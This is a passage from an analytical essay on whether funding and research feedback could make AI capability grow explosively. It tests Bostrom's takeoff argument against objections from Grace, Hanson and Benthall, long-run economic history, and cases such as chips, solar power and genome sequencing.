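Bostrom's falling difficulty is a favourable assumption. In the research equation from the first section, it corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, which means that researchers never duplicate one another's work and that each further percentage gain is as easy as the last. His constant difficulty corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 1. To allow for other values, suppose that research effort, E, rises as A^ε, where A is the level of AI technology and ε is the funding response. The percentage growth rate of A is then

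growth rate = constant × A^(λε − β)

Growth accelerates only if λε is greater than β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λε is smaller, growth slows even though funding keeps rising. Since r is λ/β, the condition for acceleration is equivalent to ε > 1/r.

The next table uses λ = 0.5, so quadrupling effort doubles the pace of research. Its last two columns show how long each doubling of AI capability takes compared with the previous one.

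| Funding response ε | Effort when capability doubles | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays the same | 1.41 times as long | 2 times as long |
| 1 | doubles | equally long | 1.41 times as long |
| 1.5 | rises 2.8-fold | 0.84 times as long | 1.19 times as long |
| 2 | quadruples | 0.71 times as long | equally long |
| 3 | rises eightfold | 0.5 times as long | 0.71 times as long |

Each time capability doubles, effort must more than double if β = 0.5 and more than quadruple if β = 1. Exact quadrupling (ε = 2) would only keep growth exponential in the second case, and even that would require a millionfold rise in effort for a thousandfold gain in capability. That is far more than an investment boom could pay for unless research and computing also became much cheaper.

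The funding response, ε, measures the increase in effort, which can be smaller than the increase in spending. Suppose investors double their spending on chips whenever capability doubles, but their demand raises chip prices by 20% each time. If chips are the only input, effort rises only 1.67-fold, so ε is about 0.74. With λ and β both at 0.5, growth would be exponential if chip prices stayed constant, but the price increases make the growth rate fall over time.

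Funding can also grow for reasons unrelated to AI's success. If effort grows at a steady rate n, AI capability settles into steady growth at the rate λn/β, as the first section explained, so progress doesn't keep accelerating. This is the only rate at which the numerator and denominator of E^λ / A^β grow equally fast. With λ = 0.5 and effort doubling every 12 months, AI capability doubles every 12 months if β = 0.5 and every 24 months if β = 1.

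A single large investment raises AI's growth rate only temporarily. Suppose effort has been doubling every 12 months, suddenly quadruples, and then resumes its old growth. With λ = 0.5, AI's growth rate doubles at once. It is still a third above its old level after two years, and a seventh above it after four. In the long run, AI ends up two years ahead of where it would have been, whatever the value of β, because the investment raised effort to a level it would otherwise have reached two years later.

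This makes it hard to recognise a funding loop from growth figures alone. If both effort and capability double every year, success may be attracting money (ε = 1), or investors may be increasing their budgets for unrelated reasons. Only a stall in AI progress would show the difference, because funding would stop growing if it depended on success and keep growing if it didn't.

### Grace's objections

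Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book in 2014, tried to state the chapter's argument as a series of steps in *Superintelligence 6*. In slightly shortened form, they are:

1. Growth in intelligence equals effort divided by difficulty.
2. Difficulty will probably fall or stay the same when AI reaches human level.
3. Effort will increase after AI reaches human level.
4. The ratio of effort to difficulty will stay similarly high for a while before the crossover.
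5. Either a high ratio before the crossover will produce explosive growth, or the crossover is close.
6. Human-level AI will therefore reach the crossover within minutes to years.
7. After the crossover, effort will climb ever faster, in line with the AI's own capacity.
8. Difficulty won't grow much between the crossover and superintelligence.
9. AI will therefore go from the crossover to superintelligence within minutes to years.
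10. Human-level AI will therefore probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

Grace added some of these steps herself, apparently 4, 5 and 8, because the argument seemed to need them. She called step 1 true by definition, and for the rest she either cited pages of the book or derived them from earlier steps. She considered step 5 the most controversial and didn't think the argument as a whole succeeded.

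Her main objection was that Bostrom had not shown that the extra effort would be enough. She agreed that people would put more into AI if it became very interesting. But to reach the crossover, a project's own output must become a bigger source of useful inputs than the whole outside world, and other projects often attract more effort without this happening. Bostrom would need to show either that the increase in effort would be unusually large or that the crossover was unusually close, and he gives no scale for either. She wrote that his argument was too qualitative to distinguish AI from other technologies. She concluded that the chapter had not made the case for a fast takeoff, but not that one was impossible.

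Grace used Google to illustrate the problem. Suppose its engineers make internet searches 10% faster, and its employees spend about 0.5% of their working time on searches. The improvement saves 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. Even instant search would save them at most 0.5%. The feedback would be noticeable only if Google's products supported nearly everything its employees did, from driving to organising their thoughts, and all those products improved at once.

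The example also applies to AI that helps with only part of research. Funding isn't limited to one part, because a company can spend its revenue on any input it lacks. Faster searches might not help Google's engineers much, but the extra advertising income pays for more engineers. Grace's crossover test counts what a project contributes directly to its own work, and she points out that a very large project might still get most of its inputs through trade. Such a project could grow extremely quickly without ever reaching the crossover.

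Grace's objection to the scale of the funding effect remains, and the values of λ, ε and β needed to check whether λε > β are missing. Ordinary technologies can attract more money as they improve and still not explode if the response is too weak or the returns diminish too quickly. Treating AI as an exception would require showing that it has a higher ε, a lower β or a higher λ. Grace saw surprisingly little relationship between funding and progress in renewable energy, though she had not studied the data closely.

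She also doubted the sudden fall in difficulty. Bostrom suggests a new human-level AI could quickly improve by reading the internet or running on many more computers, but Grace expected developers to have already used such easy gains on the way to human level. A participant in the reading group replied that a human-level AI might earn or steal the money for resources its developers couldn't previously afford, but conceded that this would matter mostly for a very small project, not one with a government's budget.

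The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection in a 2014 review on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He asked how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could improve software faster than everyone else put together. Better software may help people write still better software, but if it helps outsiders nearly as much, the project gains little advantage over them. The project could keep its advances secret, but it would then lose the revenue it needs to grow. Hanson was arguing against a "local explosion", in which a single project takes over the world within weeks. He accepted that smarter machines might greatly increase growth across the economy. His objection therefore doesn't rule out an explosion involving many companies, which could sell their products and reinvest the income.

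### Benthall's objection

Grace and Hanson mostly question how much effort a project could gain, while Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, focuses on difficulty. He starts with a version of Bostrom's model in which effort is partly constant and partly proportional to intelligence. If difficulty is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out, and growth approaches a straight line. Difficulty might rise because the easiest improvements come first.

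Bostrom explicitly allows for a moderate rise in difficulty, so Benthall is wrong to say that he doesn't mention the possibility. But none of the equations in Box 4 includes such a rise, and Benthall's example shows how much that omission matters.

To find out whether difficulty really would rise, Benthall looks at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. He models a system that starts with some beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. It could try to improve in four ways:

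- It could calculate its updates more accurately, but it can't do better than a perfect calculation.
- It could calculate them faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with better beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence.
- It could collect better data, but it must get them from the outside world, and the difficulty depends on the circumstances.

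He concludes that an AI could not get far by rewriting its own algorithms and would mainly need better hardware and data. He concedes that this is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

When Benthall posted *Don't Fear the Reaper* on LessWrong, commenters objected that he had shown only that improvement must stop somewhere, and that a limit far above human level wouldn't prevent an explosion in the range that matters. One also argued that better prediction takes more than faster or more exact updates. In this commenter's view, a reasoner with limited data and memory needs good approximations and simple models of the world, which leave much more room for improvement. Another agreed with Benthall that difficulty can't stay constant forever, but noted that mould in a fridge and a nuclear explosion both grow exponentially at first and then level off, and that the difference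 between them is scale.

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, likewise accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. He points to a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs predicted political events more accurately than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were better than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. Ordinary human performance can therefore be exceeded, at least for questions of that kind, but the shape of growth depends on how quickly further gains become harder, which the tournament didn't measure.

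One commenter argued that difficulty would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence to rule out an explosion. In Benthall's model, a proportional rise makes growth linear, but even a weaker rise makes it slower than exponential. For example, if difficulty rises with the square root of intelligence, intelligence eventually grows with the square of time. Whether that still counts as an explosion depends on how fast it is and how far it continues.

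Like Box 4, Benthall's model keeps outside effort constant. If difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, outside effort that rises faster than the square of intelligence would still produce accelerating growth, since his assumption corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 2. Effort would have to more than quadruple each time intelligence doubled, which would be a very strong funding response. But a well-funded project can buy better hardware and more data, the two routes that Benthall leaves open.

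## World economic history: smooth acceleration or a series of steps

For most of history, people did all the research, and the size of the population depended on the success of earlier research. Better farming fed more people, who had more ideas, including ideas about farming. This is the longest record of research effort growing because earlier research succeeded, and economists often cite it as a case of super-exponential growth. They disagree about whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few large steps.

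### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer (1993) put this loop into equations in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Inventing something takes the same effort however many people use it. Kremer assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so a population twice as large improves technology twice as fast. He also assumes, like Thomas Malthus, that technology limits population. Because land is fixed, extra people leave less food for each person, and population settles at the level where income is just enough to keep it steady.

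Let A be the level of technology, p the population, h each person's contribution to the growth of technology, and s the share of output that goes to land. Income per person is then A/p^s, and if it stays constant, p must grow 1/s times as fast as A. Two lines give the result:

growth rate of A = h·p

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A)/s = (h/s)·p

The percentage growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This pattern is called hyperbolic growth.

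The loop works like the case in the previous section where outside effort follows success, but with births in place of investment. If land's share is a third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people, so ε is 3. Growth accelerates when λε is greater than β, which with λ = 1 means any β below 3. Growth could therefore have kept accelerating even if ideas became much harder to find.

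Kremer's population figures go back a million years. The growth rates in the table are averages up to the next date in his data.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,000 years |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 500 years |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 1,240 years |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 155 years |
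| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 38 years |

Between 10,000 BC and 1960, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate rose about 450-fold, roughly as the loop predicts. However, growth was slower in AD 1 than a thousand years earlier.

Two pieces of evidence from Kremer suggest that the number of people affected how fast technology advanced. If technology had instead accelerated by itself, its growth rate would have had to rise about eightfold each time technology doubled to match the population record. Kremer points out that technology doubled after the Second World War without any such jump. He also found that among societies with no contact with one another, those that started with more people had faster technological change.

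### The doomsday formula

Kremer built on a November 1960 paper in *Science*, in which the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. Their formula puts population at roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, population was doubling about every 30 years when they wrote. Under the formula, the doubling time would fall to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025, and population would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

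The exact day was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) criticises Birchenall's 2026 reflection on the paper for missing this humour. Rocha argues that von Foerster never expected the disaster and thought society would find a way to regulate its population.

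The formula predicted world population well for about 30 years after publication. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, and Kremer's table has 5.3 billion. But population growth had already stopped accelerating. By 1980 the growth rate had fallen to 1.8% a year, below the 2.1% the formula required. Population stayed near the curve for another decade or so because it had grown faster than the formula in the 1950s and 1960s, so the change showed up in the totals long after it happened.

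### How prosperity ended the loop

Population growth slowed because people became richer and had fewer children, not because they ran out of food. Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts immediately to better technology, but hyperbolic growth eventually requires population to grow faster than people can have and raise children. Technology then improves too fast for population to keep up, and income per person rises.

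Extra income speeds up population growth at low incomes but slows it at high incomes, partly because higher wages mean parents give up more income to spend time on children, and because families invest more in each child's education. In Kremer's fuller model, the loop therefore ends once it has raised incomes far enough. Ord raises a similar limit when he doubts that generation times in AI can keep getting shorter, since each round of the population loop required a new generation of people.

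Worldwide, women had almost five children on average in the early 1950s. The average is now 2.3, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, which summarises United Nations projections that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

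In the research equation, this means ε fell from about 3 to zero or below. Better technology no longer increases research effort, so technology grows at λ/β times the rate at which effort grows for other reasons. Kremer illustrates this with population growth of 1% a year and productivity growth of 2% in the economies that do most research. Combined with the historical record, those figures imply a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6. If population then stopped growing, technology's steady 2% growth would also end, unless a larger share of people did research or machines did it instead.

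A funding loop doesn't have to wait for children to grow up, but it also depends on how people respond to progress, and that response can change. Kremer's loop could run for millennia with a high ε and still stop within a few decades once people began having fewer children as they got richer.

### Hanson's sequence of eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson interprets history as a series of growth steps, using total world output instead of population. Most of his data come from DeLong (1998), who built his output series on Kremer's population figures, so the two readings share much of their evidence.

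Hanson first adds up four exponentials, each of which dominates for a time. He then tries a more flexible formula with three exponentials, in which an old and a new way of producing things can compete or help each other.

| Era | Doubling time, four exponentials | Starts to dominate | Doubling time, three exponentials | Starts to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
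| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed transition | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions differ from the data by less than 2% on average, while the best hyperbola differs by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. But four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers, compared with about three for a simple hyperbola, so they should fit more closely.

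Hanson attributes each step to a new, faster-growing sector that overtakes the old economy, as AI output overtook human output in the earlier example. He suggests that a new way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. That would explain why industry didn't start in the Stone Age.

If the next step resembles earlier ones, Hanson's preferred three-exponential version has the world economy doubling every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, probably starting within a century. The four-exponential version gives a doubling time of about 18 days to four years. These forecasts rest on only three or four past changes of speed, including the change from growth in animal brains to growth in human economies.

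The preferred version has also fit the data poorly since Hanson published it. It puts the midpoint of the transition from farming to industry in 2020, when output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years. World output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

### Investment in Roodman's model

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returns to smooth acceleration but adds random shocks, such as plagues or lucky inventions. In his model, the growth rate of world output depends on the level of output. He fitted the model to estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019 and found that each doubling of output raised the growth rate by about 46%. This is less than the 100% in Kremer's simple loop, but still enough for output to become infinite in finite time. The model's median date for this is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

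Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite. Writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he treats the result as a sign that growth is unstable and could lead to an explosion or a collapse. In one simulation, a booming economy uses up its natural resources and then shrinks.

In Roodman's model, growth accelerates because the economy invests some of its output in improving technology and increasing every other input. In the standard growth model of the economist Robert Solow, by contrast, technology and the workforce grow at rates set outside the model, and the economy settles into steady growth.

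He gives an example with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, investment adds a unit to each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have gone from 1 to 2 to 4, which is only exponential growth.

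This is a funding loop for a whole economy. Investors don't have to become more enthusiastic, because a constant share of a larger output funds more research. Roodman finds that the loop can accelerate even if ideas become harder to find. But in his example higher output also increases the number of workers, and that link has weakened as people have had fewer children. He accepts that if an important input grows at a fixed rate, it can hold the whole economy to steady growth.

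Roodman's statistical model also fits the last two centuries poorly. When he fitted it only to data from before each date, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of simulated histories. Growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. Roodman concludes that the nineteenth century broke with the past, as one would expect if the industrial revolution was a separate step.

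### Garfinkel's objections

The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that the early data can support any smooth curve. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he finds that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also finds little sign in archaeological estimates of hyperbolic growth before modern times. Growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a long-standing trend. Hanson's eras also rely on poor data for foragers and early farmers, as he admits in *Testing My Growth Model*.

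An error in a single population estimate can reverse the apparent trend. On Kremer's figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,130 years from then until 1500. If the true population in AD 1 was 50% higher, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,040 years, which means growth slowed rather than accelerated.

Paul Christiano, who proposed the takeoff test described earlier, accepted in a comment that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 may be too noisy to use. But he pointed out that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are best, and that three plain exponentials fit this period very badly. He still considered continuous acceleration with random shocks the simpler explanation, even if the earlier figures are left out. He did see a good reason for a step when farming began, because farming lets people increase their food supply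 in a way that foraging does not.

Roodman made a different objection in his own reply to Garfinkel. Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output, but a weaker rise of the same mathematical form would also make output infinite in finite time. Rejecting Kremer's exact loop therefore doesn't rule out singular growth. Roodman agreed that growth may come in episodes, and that these may all be in the past, but he knew of no simple equations that would produce such episodes.

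The evidence that growth has accelerated since 1500 is much stronger than the evidence for an accelerating curve stretching back 12,000 years. But the five centuries since 1500 contain only one industrial revolution, so it is hard to tell from them whether growth accelerated smoothly or rose in one large step.

### What each reading implies for AI

If the smooth reading is right, acceleration is normal whenever the inputs to research grow with output, and the steady growth of the last century is the exception that needs explaining. The end of the population loop is an obvious but incomplete explanation. Roodman notes that income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth has fallen from 2.9% to 0.7%. On this reading, rising investment could restart acceleration if it bought enough of whatever research lacks.

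If growth comes in steps, each step needs its own cause, such as farming or industry. More investment in the existing way of doing things would produce more of the same exponential growth, though it might help the economy reach the threshold for the next step. As AI Impacts points out, growth could stay below the forecast based on smooth acceleration for some time and then become much faster. A long steady trend would therefore be weak evidence that no step was coming.

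Steps can also add up to singular growth. Suppose output doubles nine times in every era, 150 times as fast as in the era before. If it doubled every two weeks in one era, it would double about every two hours in the next, and that era and the infinitely many after it would all be over within a day. Roodman mentions this possibility. Hanson thinks it is unreasonable to expect an endless series, and that growth this fast would reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

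## What happened when other technologies received more money

In the population loop, the extra researchers came from people having children. Computer chips, renewable energy and genome sequencing are closer comparisons for AI, because governments and companies decided how much to spend on them.

### Computer chips

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers kept up this pace for nearly half a century, but Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

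Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. For chips, they explain in a 2017 working paper of the same name, they added up research spending at 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers around the world, using patents to estimate how much of a conglomerate's spending went on semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of male American graduates to get the number of researchers the money could hire.

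Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year. If researchers had stayed as productive as in 1971, density would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014.

The research equation explains why an 18-fold rise in research effort didn't make chip density grow faster. Percentage growth is proportional to E^λ / A^β, where E is research effort and A is the level of technology. Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1 and estimate that β is 0.2 for chips. Density rose about three-million-fold over the period, so A^β rose about 20-fold. This nearly cancelled the 18-fold rise in E^λ, and the growth rate hardly changed.

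These figures don't show how much research was duplicated. If λ is 0.75 instead of 1, β is 0.15 instead of 0.2. But r, the ratio of λ to β, is about 5 either way, because under steady growth it equals the growth rate of density divided by the growth rate of effort.

An r of 5 is very favourable to a funding loop. Growth accelerates if the funding response, ε, is greater than 1/r, so effort only had to rise by more than about 15% with each doubling of density. It rose by about 14%. The two figures are bound to be close because the estimate of r assumes steady growth, but they don't show why effort grew at this pace.

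One explanation is that effort grew by a steady percentage for reasons unrelated to progress in chip density. Growth in density would then have settled at a steady rate too. Another is that the industry treated a doubling every two years as a target, as Bloom and colleagues say many observers believe, and spent more as progress got harder in order to keep that pace.

A pure funding loop fits the record less well, because ε would have had to stay close to one value for four decades. If ε had been 0.3, effort would have risen by 23% with each doubling, and density would have been growing more than four times as fast by the end of the same three-million-fold increase. The returns to chip research were high enough for an explosion, but effort never rose fast enough to cause one.

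Most of the other technologies in the working paper would need a much stronger funding response. The last column of the table shows how much effort must rise each time the technology doubles to keep its percentage growth rate constant.

| Measure of technology | Period | β if λ = 1 | Effort needed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Sales of US companies | three decades | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
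| Productivity of the US economy | 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 3.7 to 6.8 | 13 to 111 times |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 23 to 147 times |

The ranges for crops depend on which research one counts. Under one way of counting, cotton was an exception, because its researchers became more productive. The rows also cover very different things, since doubling corn yields is a far bigger achievement than doubling chip density.

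### Disputes over the chip estimate

The 18-fold figure also depends on which research one counts. A narrower measure of semiconductor spending gives an 8-fold rise, and a broader one gives 26-fold. Intel's research alone rose 347-fold, but that figure is misleading because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that missing some early spending would lead them to exaggerate the rise. They also assume that transistor density grew at a constant rate. If Moore's law has slowed, research productivity has fallen further than they estimate.

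The cause of the decline is less certain than its direction. *Below the Surface* (2026) argues that chip makers face both physical limits and rising costs, and that the two are hard to separate. The cause matters for forecasts because a β of 0.2 might continue to hold if improvements simply get harder to find, but difficulty could rise much more steeply near a physical limit.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". It says that chip density has doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips about 32 million times as dense, and that it is unsurprising for the next doubling to take 25 times as many researchers as the first. Researchers have become far more productive in absolute terms. By the figures for 1971 to 2014, each researcher added over 150,000 times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971.

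Bloom and colleagues accept part of this point, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That question is also more useful here, because steady exponential growth separates acceleration from slowdown. The blog Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up that applied the same method outside the United States and also found that ideas were getting harder to find.

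### Renewable energy

Chip research grew too smoothly to show what a sudden rise in funding does. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace turned to renewable energy, a more abrupt case, for evidence of how much funding and attention speed up research. Funding in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose steeply around 1980, which she attributes to President Carter's energy policies and the 1979 oil crisis.

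She compared this surge with indicators of progress from the Performance Curves Database, a collection of long-run trends in technology. Some of the curves were "shockingly straight", with no obvious bend after funding increased.

Grace picked renewable energy before she knew the result, because it came early in the database and she expected its funding to have been unstable. But it is only one example, she compared the charts by eye, and the surge is more than 40 years old. Research can also take a long time to affect costs. If a grant in 1980 led to a better solar panel in 1992, nobody would see the connection by looking for a bend around 1980.

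A short surge might be hard to see even without a delay. Suppose funding doubles for five years and then returns to its old level. With λ = 0.5, research is about 1.4 times as fast for those five years, which adds roughly two years of progress. If costs normally fall by 7% a year, they end up about 14% below their previous trend. On a chart covering a tenfold fall in cost, the line would still look nearly straight. Grace's comparison is evidence against a large response to funding, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

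Research budgets also leave out the money that customers spend. Since the 1970s, the price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. Economists call this learning by doing, because manufacturers improve their methods as they produce more. This may create another funding loop, in which cheaper panels attract more buyers and the extra production makes panels cheaper still.

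This loop accelerates only if buyers respond strongly to lower prices. If the price falls by 20% each time total production doubles, total production grows exponentially when a 1% price cut raises annual sales by about 3.1%. A stronger response makes growth faster than exponential, and a weaker one makes it slower. Subsidies can also increase sales, but then part of the growth comes from government decisions rather than the technology's success.

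It is hard to tell how much of the fall in price is due to learning by doing. If production doubles at regular intervals, prices that fall by a fixed percentage every year will also fall by a fixed percentage with every doubling, whatever makes them fall.

### Genome sequencing

The cost of reading a person's DNA fell faster than the cost of computing. The original Human Genome Project cost about $2.7 billion, according to *Below the Surface*, and sequencing a genome for research now costs less than $500. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked the cost at the sequencing centres it funds.

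| Period | Cost per genome at the start | Cost at the end | Fall | Average halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 13-fold | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 920-fold | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $562 | 14-fold | 34 months |

Between 2007 and 2011, the cost of sequencing a genome fell four times as fast as before. The faster decline didn't last, although it looks like a growth step. After 2011, the cost fell more slowly than it had before 2007. Anyone who extended the 2007–2011 trend would have predicted that sequencing a genome would cost less than a cent by 2020.

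The cost of sequencing a genome did fall below its old trend and stay there. If it had kept falling at its 2001 to 2007 pace, a genome would still have cost about $1.3 million in October 2011, 168 times the actual figure. The gap shrank over the next decade, and by May 2022 the old trend would have brought the cost down to about $14,000, 25 times the actual figure.

The break coincided with a change of method. Until October 2007, the figures are for Sanger sequencing, which reads stretches of 500 to 600 DNA letters. From January 2008, they are for "second-generation" machines, most of which read much shorter stretches but far more of them at once. Costs fell 21-fold in the first year after the switch and fivefold in the second.

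The change looks sudden partly because of how NHGRI compiled the figures. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that NHGRI often collected data on new machines before the centres used them in production, but added no data from second-generation machines to the curve until 2008. This delay could make a more gradual change look like a sharp break.

The size of the break also depends on the measure. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of sequencing a million letters fell 26-fold, but the cost of a genome fell only about fivefold. Short stretches are harder to piece together, so NHGRI assumed that the new machines had to read each part of a genome 30 times on average, compared with 6 times for Sanger sequencing. Even the fivefold figure is an estimate, because for most of the period NHGRI calculated the cost of a human genome from the price of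 sequencing all kinds of DNA.

### Did money cause the break in sequencing costs?

A rise in spending at the sequencing centres can't explain the break. NHGRI's budget for them peaked at $199 million in 2002 and fell to $123 million by 2008. It then fell to $110 million by 2011, while sequencing costs dropped 920-fold.

Funding for new methods is a more plausible cause of the fall in sequencing costs. In February 2004, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) invited researchers to apply for grants to develop cheaper sequencing. The Scientist's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant* reported that sequencing a mammal-sized genome cost $10 million to $50 million at the time, and that the agency hoped to cut this 10,000-fold in ten years. The estimated cost per genome from NHGRI, which is part of the NIH, fell about 7,000-fold between January 2004 and January 2014, to roughly $4,000, and first dropped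 below $1,000 in November 2019.

NHGRI's *$1,000 Genome Program* lists new rounds of grants almost every year until 2014. The programme started four years before the break, which left time for some of its research to reach the market. But the sums were small compared with the centres' budgets, and they didn't rise sharply when costs began to plunge. The announced grants grew by about a third, from more than $15 million in August 2007 (NHGRI, 2007) to more than $20 million a year later (NHGRI, *New Grants Drive Development of Rapid, Cost-Effective Sequencing Technologies*, 2008), while the pace of cost reduction quadrupled.

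These figures exclude research spending by the makers of sequencing machines, and NHGRI's costs per genome exclude technology development. A surge in private research could therefore have contributed to the fall in costs. The public record suggests that money helped pay for new methods, which then cut costs much faster than one would expect from the increase in public funding alone.

The research equation can produce such a break only if effort jumps sharply or the equation changes. A new method can change the equation by making many new, easy improvements possible. That would explain the sudden acceleration, and also the slowdown after the easiest improvements to the new machines had been made. A new way of building or training AI models could cause a similar burst, even if funding grew steadily. But the burst would need further new methods, or some other feedback, to continue.

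### When more money mostly raises pay

None of these histories shows what would have happened without the extra money. For that, one needs a comparison group that didn't receive it.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used US survey data on pay to study where government research money goes. Most research spending pays salaries, and higher pay increases the supply of scientists only slightly, so when the government spends more, a significant part of the money goes to higher wages for research workers. The effect was strongest in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

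*Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about Goolsbee's findings, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, didn't get the same pay rises. If pay had been rising for all engineers, these groups should have benefited too.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. When government funding raises researchers' pay, it also makes research more expensive for companies that receive no government money. Those companies may then do less research, so total research effort can rise by less than the government's contribution.

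This evidence shows how much research effort money buys, whereas λ describes how much progress that effort produces. Treating spending as effort will therefore give the wrong λ, and the estimate will be too low if pay rises with the budget. Suppose a research budget doubles and progress speeds up 1.41-fold, which suggests a λ of 0.5. If pay rose by 20% at the same time, the doubled budget bought only 1.67 times as much work, so λ is about 0.68.

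The same problem could affect the estimate for chips. Bloom and colleagues adjusted spending for the pay of graduates in general. If chip researchers' pay rose faster than that without any improvement in their work, research effort rose less than 18-fold.

### Wartime research contracts

Over decades, a surge in funding can also bring new people into a field. During the Second World War, the US government set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) to pay companies and universities for military research. Between 1940 and 1945, it signed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, more than five times the share before the war.

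Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used these contracts to study the long-run effects of a temporary surge. They grouped US patents into clusters by county and technology, such as electronics patents in one county. They calculated the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that came from OSRD research, then compared patenting before and after the war in clusters with higher and lower shares. The clusters had followed similar trends before the war, which makes it more likely that the contracts caused the later difference.

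By 1970, the clusters with the most wartime research were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with none. A doubling of the OSRD share was associated with 20% more patenting by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. The increase was much larger in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of wartime radar research. Electronics patenting there rose nearly 30-fold during the war and fell back briefly, but by 1960 it was ten times its pre-war level.

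In the research equation, a temporary rise in effort can't keep research output growing for 25 years after it ends. Something else must have increased, and Gross and Sampat find it was largely local research activity. New firms started up, others moved in, and inventors built on one another's work. The later patents didn't come mainly from follow-up work on wartime inventions, or from the firms and inventors who had held the contracts. Federal research money after the war helped, but the growth didn't depend on it.

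This is good evidence that an attention loop can outlast the money that started it. But a lead of 40% to 50% after 25 years amounts to only about 1.5% of extra growth a year, far too little for an explosion.

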